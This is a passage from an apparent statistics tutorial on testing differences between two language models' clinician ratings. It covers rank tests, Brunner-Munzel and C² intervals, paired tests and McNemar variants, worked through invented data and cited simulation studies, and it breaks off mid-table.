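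### What the null hypothesis is

Textbooks and programs do not all give the same null hypothesis for this test. In SciPy, it is that the two sets of scores come from identical distributions, so the populations of ratings for models A and B have the same shares of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s. The R Project page instead describes distributions with the same shape that differ, if at all, by a *shift*, meaning that B's distribution is A's with a constant added to every score.

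The Mann-Whitney test, which many papers describe as a comparison of medians, is one only when the two distributions differ by a constant shift, so that the medians differ by the same amount as every other quantile. Ratings on a bounded scale rarely meet this condition. If both models sometimes get the top rating of 5, B's ratings cannot be A's plus a positive constant, because A's 5s would have to become ratings above 5.

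In the dental study, the median accuracy rating was 5 for both Claude and Qwen, but the p-value was 0.0002 because Qwen's cases fell short of a 5 more often. Medians can also jump when very little has changed. In the invented data, A's median is 3.5 and B's is 4. If one of A's 3s had been a 4, both medians would be 4, but U would only fall from 552.5 to 543. When R estimates the shift between two groups, it estimates the median of all the differences between a score from one group and a score from the other. According to the R Project page, it is a common misconception that this is the difference in the groups' medians.

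The two distributions can also differ without either model tending to score higher. If model A scores 3 on every case, while model B scores 1 on half its cases and 5 on the other half, B beats A exactly half the time. In *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, Grendár (2025) argues that identical distributions are the wrong null hypothesis for this reason, and that the test actually examines whether the chance of one model beating the other, counting a tie as half a win, is 0.5.

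The argument rests partly on David van Dantzig's 1951 proof that, given enough data, the test is certain to detect a difference only if the chance that a random score from one group beats a random score from the other is not 0.5. Grendár adds a simulation with 1,000 scores in each group, drawn from two normal distributions with the same centre and standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. Over 10,000 repeats, the share of wins averaged 0.500, the same as would be expected if the two distributions were identical.

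The share of wins had a standard deviation of 0.0155, whereas the usual variance formula, which assumes identical distributions, gives 0.0129. Results far from 0.5 were therefore more common than the formula predicts, and about 11% of such studies would be significant at the 5% level. Collecting more data would not lower this percentage. The standard test's p-value is therefore strictly valid for the hypothesis that the distributions are identical, but only approximately valid for the hypothesis that neither model tends to win, which is nearly always the one that researchers comparing two models care about.

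### When one model's scores are more scattered

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the spread of the two sets of scores and the sizes of the groups. Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022), in *The Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem in Small Samples*, measured it by simulation. They drew two groups from distributions in which neither tends to give higher scores than the other, ran the test at the 5% level, and counted how often the result was significant. These are false positives, or *type I errors*, and a sound test should produce them 5% of the time. Each figure comes from 100,000 simulated studies.

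In one set of simulations the scores followed normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 3. In another they were ratings on a 5-point scale, where one group got mostly 3s and 4s and the other group's ratings were spread almost evenly over all five points.

| Group sizes | Normal scores, standard deviations 1 and 3 | 5-point ratings, unequal spread |
|---|---|---|
| 30 narrow, 30 wide | 7.0% | 5.8% |
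| 30 narrow, 15 wide | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| 15 narrow, 30 wide | 3.2% | 3.2% |

When both groups came from the same distribution, the false-positive rate with 30 scores in each group was 5.0% for normal scores and 4.9% for ratings. Unequal spread can raise the rate, most of all when the smaller group has the wider spread. With 75 narrowly spread scores and 15 widely spread ones, the rate reached 14.6% for normal scores and 12.1% for ratings.

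This happens because U counts the pairs in which one group's score is higher than the other's. A score from the wide group usually lies above or below nearly all of the narrow group's scores, so each wide score changes U a lot. If there are only fifteen of them, a chance surplus of high ones is quite likely, and U varies more than the formula predicts. For the normal scores with 30 narrow and 15 wide, the true standard deviation of U is about 21% larger than the formula's. With 15 narrow and 30 wide, the chance variation averages out better and the true standard deviation is about 9% smaller than the formula's, so the test produces too few false positives and misses real differences more often.

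Unequal spread is mostly a minor concern for a study with thirty cases per model. With equal groups and 5-point ratings, even a severe difference in spread raised the false positive rate from 5% to only 5.8%. The invented ratings have similar standard deviations (0.86 and 0.95), so unequal spread has almost no effect on their p-value of 0.11. If a study has twice as many cases for one model as for the other, and the ratings of one are clearly more scattered, the Brunner-Munzel test is the safer choice because it does not assume identical distributions. A version of it kept the false positive rate between 5.0% and 5.3% in these simulations.

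Rank tests help with non-normal distributions and extreme values, but they do not remove the effect of unequal spread, as simulations by Nowak and colleagues show. Researchers sometimes mistakenly cite unequal variances as a reason to use them. In the dental study, Abozaed and colleagues chose rank tests because the scores were not normally distributed and a preliminary test found unequal variances. The choice did no harm there, because the groups were equal in size and the standard deviations of Claude's and Qwen's scores, 0.99 and 1.49, did not differ enough to matter.

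### The t-test as a rival

The *t-test* compares means instead of ranks. It divides the difference between the two means by its standard error, then finds the probability of a ratio at least that large if the population means were equal. In the invented data, the difference is 0.37 points and its standard error, for separate patients, is 0.23. This gives a t of 1.57 and a p-value of 0.12, compared with 0.11 from the Mann-Whitney test. The two tests usually agree this closely, though people have long argued about which one to use for ratings.

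One practical argument for the t-test is that it tests the difference in mean rating, which most papers report. Its defenders also point out that only the means, not the individual ratings, need to be roughly normally distributed. The best direct evidence on 5-point scales comes from *Five-Point Likert Items* (de Winter and Dodou, 2010). It defined fourteen populations of ratings, such as one in which 90% of ratings were 5 and one with 45% at each end of the scale. For each combination of populations, it drew 10,000 pairs of samples, with 10, 30 or 200 ratings per group as well as unequal groups, and ran both tests on every pair.

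The Mann-Whitney test and the t-test detected a difference about equally often for most combinations. With 30 ratings per group, the Mann-Whitney test detected a difference up to 19 percentage points more often when one population was heavily bunched at the top or in the middle of the scale. The t-test detected one up to 26 points more often when one population was split between the two ends. Both tests had few false positives, with a rate above 6% in only one setting.

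De Winter and Dodou measured false positives only with two samples from the same population, so they did not test unequal spread, which caused the errors in the simulations by Nowak and colleagues. De Winter and Dodou's conclusion that researchers need not worry about false positives therefore applies only when the two models' ratings have the same distribution. The same limit applies to their advice to prefer the ordinary t-test to Welch's version, which is designed for unequal spread. With equal numbers of cases the choice hardly matters, because both versions give the same t.

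De Winter and Dodou's comparison of power also needs careful reading, because they counted a test as successful whenever it told two different populations apart, whatever the difference was. For instance, with 200 ratings per group, they compared a population with a mean of 3.70, in which 40% of ratings were 5 but 15% were 1, with one that had a mean of 3.54 and was mostly 3s and 4s. The t-test missed the difference in 71% of samples and the Mann-Whitney test in 9%. The t-test missed it more often because it compares the means, which are only 0.16 points apart. The Mann-Whitney test responds to the chance that a rating from the first population beats one from the second, which differs more clearly from a half.

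The argument against using a t-test on ratings is that they are ordinal. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, argue that averaging ratings can produce false alarms, hide real differences and even reverse the order of two groups, and that the averages alone give no reliable way to detect these errors. They recommend ordered-probit models, which treat each rating as a rounded version of an underlying continuous judgement and estimate the average and spread of that judgement for each group.

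Rounding to a rating scale can reverse the order of two models' averages. Suppose that clinicians form an impression of each answer on a continuous scale and round it to the nearest rating, with everything above 4.5 becoming a 5. Model C's answers average 4.6 before rounding, with a standard deviation of 2, and Model D's average 4.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. C's best answers are capped at 5 while its bad ones still lower its mean, so C's mean rating is 4.02 and D's is 4.38. With enough cases, a t-test would show a significantly higher mean rating for D, although C has the higher average before rounding.

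The Mann-Whitney test has the same problem. With the same numbers, D's rating beats C's 53% of the time, counting ties as half, so the ranks also favour D, though less strongly than the means do. Replacing the t-test with a rank test therefore only partly answers Liddell and Kruschke. Whether the underlying average is what matters here is also debatable. A hospital may not care how far above "excellent" an answer would have gone if the scale had allowed it, but it does care about the answers that get a 1 or a 2. On that view, the ratings correctly favour D.

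For clinical ratings of two models on separate cases, the Mann-Whitney test is a reasonable default. Good models tend to get ratings bunched near the top, and in de Winter and Dodou's simulations the test detected differences more often than the t-test when ratings were bunched. The t-test is defensible if the study set out to compare mean ratings, or if the scores are totals of several scales, which are closer to a normal distribution than single ratings. Researchers should choose the test before they see the data, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value will produce more than 5% false positives.

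## Measuring the difference when the cases are separate

With separate patients, the invented ratings gave a p-value of 0.11. A hospital cannot tell from this how much better B might be, because a p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the number of cases. The same difference that gives 0.11 with thirty cases per model would give about 0.001 with 130.

Dividing B's U statistic by the number of comparisons gives a measure of the size of the difference, 552.5/900, or 0.614. This estimates the *Mann-Whitney effect*, the probability that a random rating for B exceeds a random rating for A, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither model tends to score higher, and a value of 1 means that every rating for B is higher than every rating for A.

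### One effect under several names

Medical papers report this quantity in several forms. The *rank-biserial correlation* is the share of comparisons that B wins minus the share it loses, here (424 − 219)/900, or 0.228. Doubling the Mann-Whitney effect and subtracting 1 gives the same number. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no difference. *Gender differences in pre-surgical motivations, expectations, and patient-reported outcomes*, a study of jaw surgery patients, notes that it is also called *Cliff's delta* and treats values of about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 as small, moderate and large. By those cutoffs, B's lead would be between small and moderate, but they are only conventions and can't show whether a difference matters to patients.

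The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) is the usual summary of how well a diagnostic test separates patients with a disease from those without it. It is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher result than a random patient without it, again counting ties as half. If we treat B's answers as the patients with the disease, A's answers as the patients without it, and the rating as the test result, the AUC is 0.614. Methods for putting a confidence interval around an AUC therefore also work for comparing two models.

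Some clinical trials convert the effect into odds. In *Transcutaneous Electrical Nerve Stimulation Integrated into Pants*, Opolka, Sundberg and colleagues (2024) tested electrical pain relief on 30 patients after hip surgery, 15 in each group. They divided the Mann-Whitney effect by 1 minus the effect, which for the invented data gives 0.614/0.386, or 1.59. From the odds they calculated a *number needed to treat*, which equals 1 divided by the rank-biserial correlation. For the invented data it is 4.4, or one net win for B in every 4.4 comparisons.

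All these versions ignore the size of each win. Suppose A scores 4 on all thirty of its cases, while B scores 5 on twenty and 1 on ten. The Mann-Whitney effect is 0.67 in B's favour, although a third of B's answers got the lowest possible rating. A paper should report the full distribution of ratings, or at least the share of unacceptable answers, next to the effect.

### A difference in rating points that comes out as zero

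Many readers would rather have the difference in rating points. The Mann-Whitney test is usually accompanied by an estimate of the shift, which R calculates and which is known as the *Hodges-Lehmann estimate*. For the invented data, it is the median of the 900 differences found by subtracting a rating for A from a rating for B. Of these differences, 219 are negative, 257 are zero and 424 are positive. In sorted order, the zeros fill places 220 to 476 and the median lies between places 450 and 451, so the estimate is 0, even though B's rating is higher almost twice as often as it is lower.

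Grendár describes how to get an interval for this shift by testing candidate values. For each candidate, the analyst moves one group's scores by that amount and keeps the candidate if the Mann-Whitney effect does not then differ significantly from 0.5. Lowering B's ratings by any fraction of a point turns every tie into a loss and leaves B winning 47% of the comparisons, which is not significantly different from half. Lowering them by a whole point gives 33% and raising them even slightly gives 76%, and both differ significantly from half. The interval therefore runs from 0 to 1 point, which is too wide to be much use on a scale where most ratings are 3 or 4.

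The estimate is also unstable. If three of A's twelve 4s had been 3s, the estimate would change from 0 to 1, while the Mann-Whitney effect would move only from 0.614 to 0.646. With whole-number ratings, the median difference can only be a whole or half number, and with so many ties it stays at zero until enough comparisons change. The Mann-Whitney effect uses every win, loss and tie, so it is the better effect size for ratings. Researchers who want a figure in points can add the difference in means, 0.37 here, if they accept its assumption that the steps between ratings are equal.

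The Hodges-Lehmann estimate works better for measurements with few ties, such as answer length, but skewed measurements need care. *Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide to measurements whose logarithms follow a normal distribution, explains that two groups of such measurements with different typical values also differ in shape, so no single shift describes the gap between them. If the logarithms are equally spread in both groups, a single shift does describe the gap between the logarithms, and it converts back to a ratio, such as "B's answers are 13% longer".

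### Why the U test's own variance gives no interval

Dividing the standard deviation of U from the test by 900 gives a standard error that works for a confidence interval only when the effect is close to 0.5. The effect in the invented data is close enough for the resulting interval, 0.614 ± 1.96 × 0.071, or 0.47 to 0.75, to be reasonable.

A clinical trial with a larger effect shows the problem. *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* (Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner, 2025) reanalysed data on shoulder pain after keyhole surgery in the abdomen. The trial randomly assigned 22 patients to a suction procedure that removes leftover air and 19 to a control group. All patients rated their pain from 1 (none) to 5 (severe) on the evening of the second day.

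| Pain score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction | 16 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| Control | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 19 |

There are 22 × 19, or 418, comparisons between a control patient and a suction patient. The control patient had more pain in 312 of them, less in 30 and the same in 76. With each tie counted as half, the Mann-Whitney effect is 350/418, or 0.837. The Hodges-Lehmann estimate, the median of the 418 differences, is 2 points, and it is above zero because the control patient had more pain in over half the comparisons. The U test's formula gives a standard error of 0.085, and the resulting interval runs from 0.67 to 1.005, although the effect is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

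The formula fails because it assumes identical distributions, and an interval has to allow for distributions that differ. Nowak and colleagues give this as the reason the test cannot be turned into an interval. The formula's error grows with the effect. With thirty scores in each group and no ties, the formula gives a standard error of 0.075 whatever the effect. If the true effect is 0.95, the standard error cannot be more than 0.040, by Birnbaum and Klose's 1957 inequality, because an estimate so close to 1 has little room to vary.

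### Building the Brunner-Munzel interval

A better standard error has to be estimated from the ratings themselves, without assuming that the two models perform equally well. The 900 comparisons are not independent, because each rating is used in thirty of them. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.014, about a fifth of the correct one.

Edgar Brunner and Ullrich Munzel's 2000 solution starts with *placements*, which describe where each rating falls among the other model's ratings. The placement of an answer from B is the share of A's answers that it beats, and the placement of an answer from A can be the share of B's answers that beat it. Ties count as half. For example, A has 4 ratings of 2 and 11 ratings of 3, so a 3 for B beats 4 of A's answers and ties with 11. Its placement is (4 + 5.5)/30, or 0.32.

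| Rating | Answers from A | Placement of each | Answers from B | Placement of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.47 | 12 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.13 | 8 | 0.95 |

The average placement is 0.614 for both models, the same as the Mann-Whitney effect. Each model now has thirty numbers, one per case, and the scatter in these numbers shows how much the estimate would change with other cases. The variance of the placements is 0.059 for A and 0.087 for B. The rest works like a comparison of two averages:

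standard error = √(variance for A / n for A + variance for B / n for B)

With thirty cases per model, this is √(0.059/30 + 0.087/30), or 0.070.

The standard error is itself an estimate, so Brunner and Munzel replaced the multiplier 1.96 with a slightly larger one from the *t-distribution*, which has heavier tails than the normal curve. The multiplier depends on the *degrees of freedom*, roughly the amount of information behind the standard error. They calculated the degrees of freedom with the formula from Welch's t-test. The invented data have 56 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.00, so the interval is 0.614 ± 0.140, or 0.47 to 0.75. It includes 0.5, and at its upper end B would win three comparisons out of four.

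The matching Brunner-Munzel test divides the estimate's distance from 0.5 by the same standard error. Here the test statistic is 0.114/0.070 = 1.63, and the p-value is 0.11. The interval excludes 0.5 exactly when this test is significant at the 5% level.

Two parts of the method are approximate. Welch's formula was designed for averages of independent normal scores, but here the estimated effect and its standard error are not independent of each other, as Schüürhuis and colleagues point out. The usual variance estimate can also be biased in small samples. *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (Brunner and Konietschke, 2024) derives the exact variance with ties and shows that the bias depends on the unknown distributions. Its corrected estimate subtracts the extra scatter that arises because each placement relies on a limited number of ratings from the other model.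 With thirty cases per model, the correction changes the standard error only from 0.0697 to 0.0695.

### Where the interval breaks down

The Brunner-Munzel interval extends equally far on both sides of the estimate, so near 0 or 1 it can include impossible values. In an example from Schüürhuis and colleagues, with ten measurements in one group and seven in the other, the estimated effect is 0.8, the p-value is 0.024, and the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.05.

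Cutting the interval off at 1 would make it look sensible but would not make it reliable. In the simulations by Schüürhuis and colleagues, with normally distributed scores, equal spread and groups of 15 or 30, the nominal 95% interval contained the true effect less than 92.5% of the time once that effect was above about 0.8. The interval is therefore least reliable when one model is clearly better than the other. The test has a milder problem, which is that it produces slightly too many false positives in small samples. The excess is relatively larger at strict significance levels such as 0.005, which matter when researchers correct for many comparisons.

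### Three remedies

One remedy is to compute the interval on the *logit* scale, where the logit is the natural logarithm of effect/(1 − effect). This scale has no limits, so the interval always converts back to values between 0 and 1. For the invented data, the logit is 0.464 and its standard error is 0.070/(0.614 × 0.386), or 0.294. The limits of −0.113 and 1.040 convert back to 0.47 and 0.74. Opolka and colleagues used this method in the hip surgery trial and then converted the limits into odds and numbers needed to treat. The number needed to treat is awkward to report when the interval includes 0.5. In the invented data, it would range from 2.1 in B's favour up to infinity, and then from infinity down to 18 in A's favour.

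The logit interval can contradict the Brunner-Munzel test. For the seventeen measurements, the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.94, which includes 0.5, although the test's p-value is 0.024. A test on the logit scale would agree with the interval, but it is conservative. In simulations by Nowak and colleagues with 5-point ratings, the logit test's false-positive rate was about 4.5% with thirty ratings per group and below 4% with ten. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* found the logit interval usable for ordinal data and quite robust to unequal group sizes, but not to unequal spread.

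The *studentized permutation test* uses the Brunner-Munzel statistic but replaces the t-distribution with one built by shuffling. The analyst shuffles the pooled ratings into two groups thousands of times and recomputes the effect and its standard error each time. The p-value and the multipliers for the interval come from the resulting distribution. Recomputing the standard error in every shuffle makes the method fairly robust to unequal spread, unlike the ordinary permutation test of U. Schüürhuis and colleagues recommend it for groups smaller than 15. Its interval agrees with its test, but the interval can still extend above 1, and its coverage also fell below 92.5% for effects above about 0.8.

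Schüürhuis and colleagues proposed the third remedy, the *C² test*. It uses Birnbaum and Klose's inequality, under which the variance of the estimated effect cannot exceed effect × (1 − effect) / m, where m is the size of the smaller group. For the invented data, this maximum is 0.614 × 0.386 / 30, or 0.0079. The estimated variance is 0.0048, which is 61% of the maximum. The test assumes that this percentage is the same whatever the true effect is, and uses it to calculate a separate standard error for each candidate effect.

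The interval contains every candidate value within 1.96 standard errors of 0.614, with the standard error calculated at that candidate value. For a candidate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.071 and the distance is 0.114, or 1.60 standard errors, so the interval includes 0.5. This calculation is also the C² test, with a p-value of 0.11. The full interval runs from 0.47 to 0.74. It cannot go past 1 because the standard error shrinks to zero there.

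The C² method also works when every rating for one model is better than every rating for the other. The estimated variance is then zero, so the Brunner-Munzel formula fails. The C² method uses the maximum variance instead, and with thirty cases per model its interval runs from 0.89 to 1.

| Interval | Invented ratings (effect 0.614) | Seventeen measurements (0.800) | Shoulder pain (0.837) | Test that always agrees with it |
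|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunner-Munzel | 0.47 to 0.75 | 0.55 to 1.05 | 0.70 to 0.97 | Brunner-Munzel |
| Logit | 0.47 to 0.74 | 0.49 to 0.94 | 0.67 to 0.93 | Logit version of Brunner-Munzel |
| C² | 0.47 to 0.74 | 0.53 to 0.93 | 0.68 to 0.93 | C² |

The choice of method hardly matters for the invented ratings. In the shoulder trial, every method shows that suction reduced pain. The lower limits differ by only 0.03, and the upper limit is 0.97 for the Brunner-Munzel interval and 0.93 for the other two.

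### Choosing among them

In the simulations by Schüürhuis and colleagues, the C² interval's coverage stayed above 92.5% for true effects up to about 0.85 with 15 scores in each group, and up to 0.9 with groups of 30 and 15. The C² test also generally had fewer false positives than the Brunner-Munzel test and almost the same power. However, in small samples with heavily skewed 5-point ratings, the C² test produced slightly too many false positives, probably because most ratings fell into one or two categories, as they often do for good language models. The coverage results also come from normally distributed scores, so they provide little evidence of how the interval behaves with many ties.

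For two models with about thirty separate cases each, the C² interval is a good choice when the effect is large, and the Brunner-Munzel interval is fine when it is moderate. If most ratings are 5s, the studentized permutation test is a sensible check. The p-value should come from the test that matches the interval. A p-value from the ordinary Mann-Whitney test can conflict with any of these intervals because that test calculates its standard error differently. For example, the p-value could be 0.04 while the interval includes 0.5.

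## Tests for two models scored on the same cases

Most clinical comparisons give both models the same cases, as the invented study did. The Mann-Whitney test does not use this pairing. It ranks all sixty ratings together, so its p-value of 0.11 would stay the same if someone shuffled B's ratings among the thirty cases. A paired test uses one number per case, B's rating minus A's. In the invented data, B's rating is two points higher than A's on 2 cases, one point higher on 9, equal on 17 and one point lower on 2.

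### What the shared cases add

The benefit of pairing comes from the last term in the variance of B's average lead:

variance of the mean difference = (variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance) / n

The covariance equals the correlation between the two models' ratings multiplied by their standard deviations. In the invented data, that is 0.69 × 0.86 × 0.95, or 0.56. The variance of the mean difference is then (0.74 + 0.90 − 1.13)/30, or 0.017, so the paired standard error is 0.13, compared with 0.23 if the models had been scored on separate cases.

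A correlation of 0.69 is fairly high. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on standard benchmarks and found that, on most of them, the variance of the difference between two models was close to the variance of one model's own scores. By the formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.5, at which pairing cuts the standard error by 29%. If two models each solve about half of a set of 164 programming problems, their scores would have to differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different without pairing, and by 8 points with it. Those benchmarks mark answers right or wrong, so the correlation could be different for clinicians' ratings.

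Miller recommends publishing the correlation between the two models' per-case scores alongside their overall scores. Readers can then calculate the paired standard error from each model's standard error, without the per-case scores.

### The paired t-test and the permutation test

The *paired t-test* divides the mean difference by its standard error. For the invented data this gives 0.367/0.131, or 2.80, and with 29 degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.009.

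Many researchers avoid the paired t-test because their scores do not follow a normal distribution. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) traces this concern to statistics textbooks. Of the 25 it reviewed, five require the scores themselves to be normal, and only two apply the requirement to the mean. Normality matters for the mean because the p-value depends only on the ratio of the mean to its standard error.

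The mean of thirty differences may not be close enough to normal when 17 of them are zero. The *paired permutation test* does not rely on the normal curve. If the two models were interchangeable, each case could just as well have produced the opposite difference, so the analyst flips the signs of the differences in every possible way. Ties have no sign, which leaves 13 differences and 2¹³, or 8,192, patterns. B's observed total lead is 11 points. B leads by at least 11 points in 69 of the patterns and A does in another 69, so the p-value is 138/8,192, or 0.017.

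The result is larger than the t-test's 0.009 mainly because the ratings are coarse. In 57 of those 69 patterns the lead is exactly 11 points, and the permutation test counts them all. With more cases there are too many patterns to list, so programs sample them at random. The Python library *evalci* (2026) lists every pattern for up to 12 items and samples beyond that.

### The sign test and the signed-rank test

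The *sign test* uses only the direction of each difference. B wins 11 of the 13 cases on which the models differ. If a coin toss decided each of those cases, A would win two or fewer in 92 of the 8,192 possible patterns (1 + 13 + 78). Doubling this to include equally extreme results in A's favor gives a p-value of 0.022. The test makes no assumption about the size of the steps on the scale, but it treats a gain from 2 to 4 the same as a gain from 4 to 5.

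The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also accounts for the size of the differences. The analyst drops the ties, ranks the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks for each model.

- The eleven one-point differences share ranks 1 to 11, so each gets the mid-rank of 6.
- The two two-point differences share ranks 12 and 13, so each gets 12.5.
- A's two wins are both by one point and add up to 12. This sum is called W−.
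- B's eleven wins add up to 9 × 6 + 2 × 12.5, or 79.

The p-value again comes from flipping signs. The sum for A is 12 or less only if A wins at most two of the one-point cases and neither of the two-point cases, which happens in 67 of the 8,192 sign patterns (1 + 11 + 55). Doubling this gives a p-value of 134/8,192, or 0.016.

Software can return a slightly different figure. According to SciPy's documentation, when the data contain ties or zeros, this test defaults to an exhaustive permutation for up to 13 differences and a normal approximation for more. The approximation gives 0.012 for the invented data. The "exact" option is not exact when there are ties or zeros. The documentation also warns about rounding errors. If three clinicians' ratings are averaged, 4.33 − 4 and 3.33 − 3 should be equal, but a computer may store them with different last digits and give them different ranks. Rounding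 the differences before running the test prevents this.

### What the signed-rank test assumes

Researchers often choose the signed-rank test because their data are ordinal, but *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* points out that the analyst has to rank the differences, which makes sense only if a step means the same everywhere on the scale. In the invented data, one case on which B raises the score from 2 to 3 gets the same rank as four cases on which it raises the score from 4 to 5. The sign test avoids this problem.

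The signed-rank test also assumes that the differences are symmetric around their centre, which Urbano considers a much stronger requirement than any the t-test has. Urbano studies search engines, where researchers compare two systems on the same queries. About 65% of papers in that field use the t-test and 25% use the signed-rank test, often because researchers believe the latter is safer.

The signed-rank test can favour one model even when the two have the same mean score. Suppose that over 100 cases B scores one point higher than A on 80 and four points lower on 20. The mean difference is zero, so a paired t-test finds no evidence of a difference. Although a hospital would probably prefer A, the signed-rank test favours B (p ≈ 0.009), because B's 80 small wins have a rank sum of 3,240 and A's 20 large wins have a rank sum of only 1,810.

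The signed-rank test remains reasonable for small sets of clinical ratings when neither model has a few very large losses, although Urbano concludes that researchers should stop using it. If the null hypothesis is that the two models are interchangeable on every case, the score differences are symmetric around zero and the p-value is valid. A small p-value is then evidence that the models differ, but not that B has the higher mean. Simulation studies of search systems disagree about which test is better, as Urbano acknowledges. If the estimand is the mean difference, the paired t-test addresses it more directly, and the permutation test is a good check on the t-test result.

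### What to do with the ties

More than half of the invented cases are ties, and there are two main ways of treating them. Wilcoxon's method, the default in SciPy, drops them before ranking. In 1959 John Pratt proposed ranking them with the other cases and then dropping them. Under Pratt's method, the 17 ties take ranks 1 to 17, each one-point difference gets rank 23 and each two-point difference gets 29.5. A's sum is 46 and the p-value is 0.017, which is barely different from the result with Wilcoxon's method. But a two-point win now counts only 1.3 times as much as a one-point win, instead of twice as much, so the test behaves more like the sign test.

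Pratt ranked the zeros because dropping them, as Wilcoxon did, can give a smaller p-value for weaker evidence. For the thirteen differences 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18, dropping the zero gives a two-sided p-value of 0.034. Subtracting half a point from every difference weakens the evidence for a positive effect, but the zero becomes −0.5 and stays in the ranking, and the p-value falls to 0.027. The University of Minnesota's *General Instructions* also favour keeping the zeros, because zero is smaller than any other difference and should therefore have the lowest rank. *On methods of handling ties in the wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) compared how efficiently the two methods use large samples and found that each was better in some situations. A paper should name the method it used.

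Neither method treats ties as evidence that the models are equal. If the invented study had 300 cases with 287 ties, 11 wins for B and 2 for A, the sign test would still give p = 0.022, although B's average lead would be only 0.04 points. *Pitfalls in the statistical examination and interpretation of the correspondence between physician and patient ratings* gives a real example. Patients and their physicians rated their satisfaction on six items, and the signed-rank test found a significant difference on all six, although the median difference was zero for each, as it is in the invented data. A report should therefore give the number of ties next to the p-value.

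### McNemar's test for acceptable answers

If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as acceptable, both models give an acceptable answer on 14 of the invented cases and neither does on 9. The other 7 are discordant pairs, with only B acceptable on 6 and only A acceptable on 1. *McNemar's test* assesses whether such a split could be due to chance, and its exact version is the sign test applied to the discordant pairs. A wins at most one of the seven pairs in 8 of the 128 possible patterns, and doubling that proportion gives a p-value of 0.125.

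The same answers gave a p-value of 0.016 on the full scale. Splitting the scale at a cutoff discarded six of the thirteen differences, because both ratings fell on the same side. Five of the six were wins for B, including four cases on which B scored 5 and A scored 4. Moving the cutoff does not bring the p-value below 0.05. If scores of 3 and above count as acceptable, the discordant pairs split 2 to 1 and the p-value is 1. If only a 5 counts, they split 5 to 0 and the p-value is 0.06. The exact test cannot reach 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs.

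A yes/no outcome can still be the right choice. A hospital may care only about how many answers are safe to use, so the difference between a 4 and a 5 is irrelevant. The hospital will need more cases than it would if it compared the graded scores.

The exact version makes the loss worse than it has to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and success rates. For 10 to 30 pairs, a test at the 5% level had the following rates when there was no difference:

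| Version of McNemar's test | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | p-value for the invented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.125 |
| Mid-p | 2.1% | 4.7% | 0.070 |
| Normal approximation | 3.5% | 5.3% | 0.059 |

The *mid-p* version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, here 0.125 − 7/128. Its false-positive rate is not guaranteed to stay below 5%, but it did in all 9,595 combinations. The normal approximation divides the difference between the two discordant counts by the square root of their sum, here 5/√7, and its false-positive rate slightly exceeded 5% in some combinations. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact version or the normal approximation with a continuity correction, which is as cautious as the exact version.

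*evalci* uses these two, the exact version for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the corrected approximation otherwise. The choice of version can change a conclusion. In one example that Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed, 21 children had a lung test before and after a stem cell transplant, and the discordant pairs split 7 to 1. The exact p-value was 0.070 and the mid-p value 0.039. Researchers should choose a version before they count the pairs, and mid-p is the best one for thirty cases.

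Some medical studies already use paired tests. Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, put the same 104 radiology questions to 25 models, first without help and then with a system that searches a radiology reference site in several steps. They ran McNemar's test for each model and corrected the p-values for multiple tests. With the search system, GPT-5 went from 85 to 92 correct answers (p = 0.097) and Llama3.3-70B from 79 to 86 (p = 0.212). Both models gained seven correct answers, so the totals alone don't show why the p-values differ. Llama must have had more discordant pairs, with more questions that it got right without the search and wrong with it.

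### When ignoring the pairing hides a difference, and when it invents one

A test for separate cases leaves the covariance out of its standard error, which makes the standard error too large if the correlation is positive. For equal models with equal spread and a correlation of 0.69, such a test at the 5% level would give a significant result in only about 4 studies out of 10,000. It is also more likely to miss real differences. In the invented data, the p-value is 0.11 from the Mann-Whitney test, which treats the cases as separate, and 0.016 from the signed-rank test, which pairs them. This loss of power also occurs with many questions. When Mandujano Reyes compared six models at once, the overall test statistic was 4.45 if the analysis took account of which question each score came from and 2.90 if it did not.

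If the correlation is negative, the true standard error is larger than the one the unpaired test uses, so the test gives too many false positives. With a correlation of −0.5, about 11% of studies comparing equal models would give a significant result at the 5% level. Suppose B led by 0.5 points on thirty cases, with the same spread as the invented ratings and a correlation of −0.5. An unpaired t-test would give a p-value of 0.04, and a paired t-test would give 0.09.

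Negative correlations are less common, since a case that is hard for one model is usually hard for another. They can arise if the models have complementary strengths, for example if one is better on drug treatment and the other on surgery. Ranking two answers against each other always produces a negative correlation, because one model's first place is the other's second. With thirty such rankings, a Mann-Whitney test is significant once a model gets 19 first places, while the sign test requires 21. If the two models are equally good, one of them still gets at least 19 first places in 20% of studies.

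The totals for each model cannot show which of these situations applies. The invented ratings could be rearranged so that B's best answers fall on A's worst cases:

| Difference (B − A) | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
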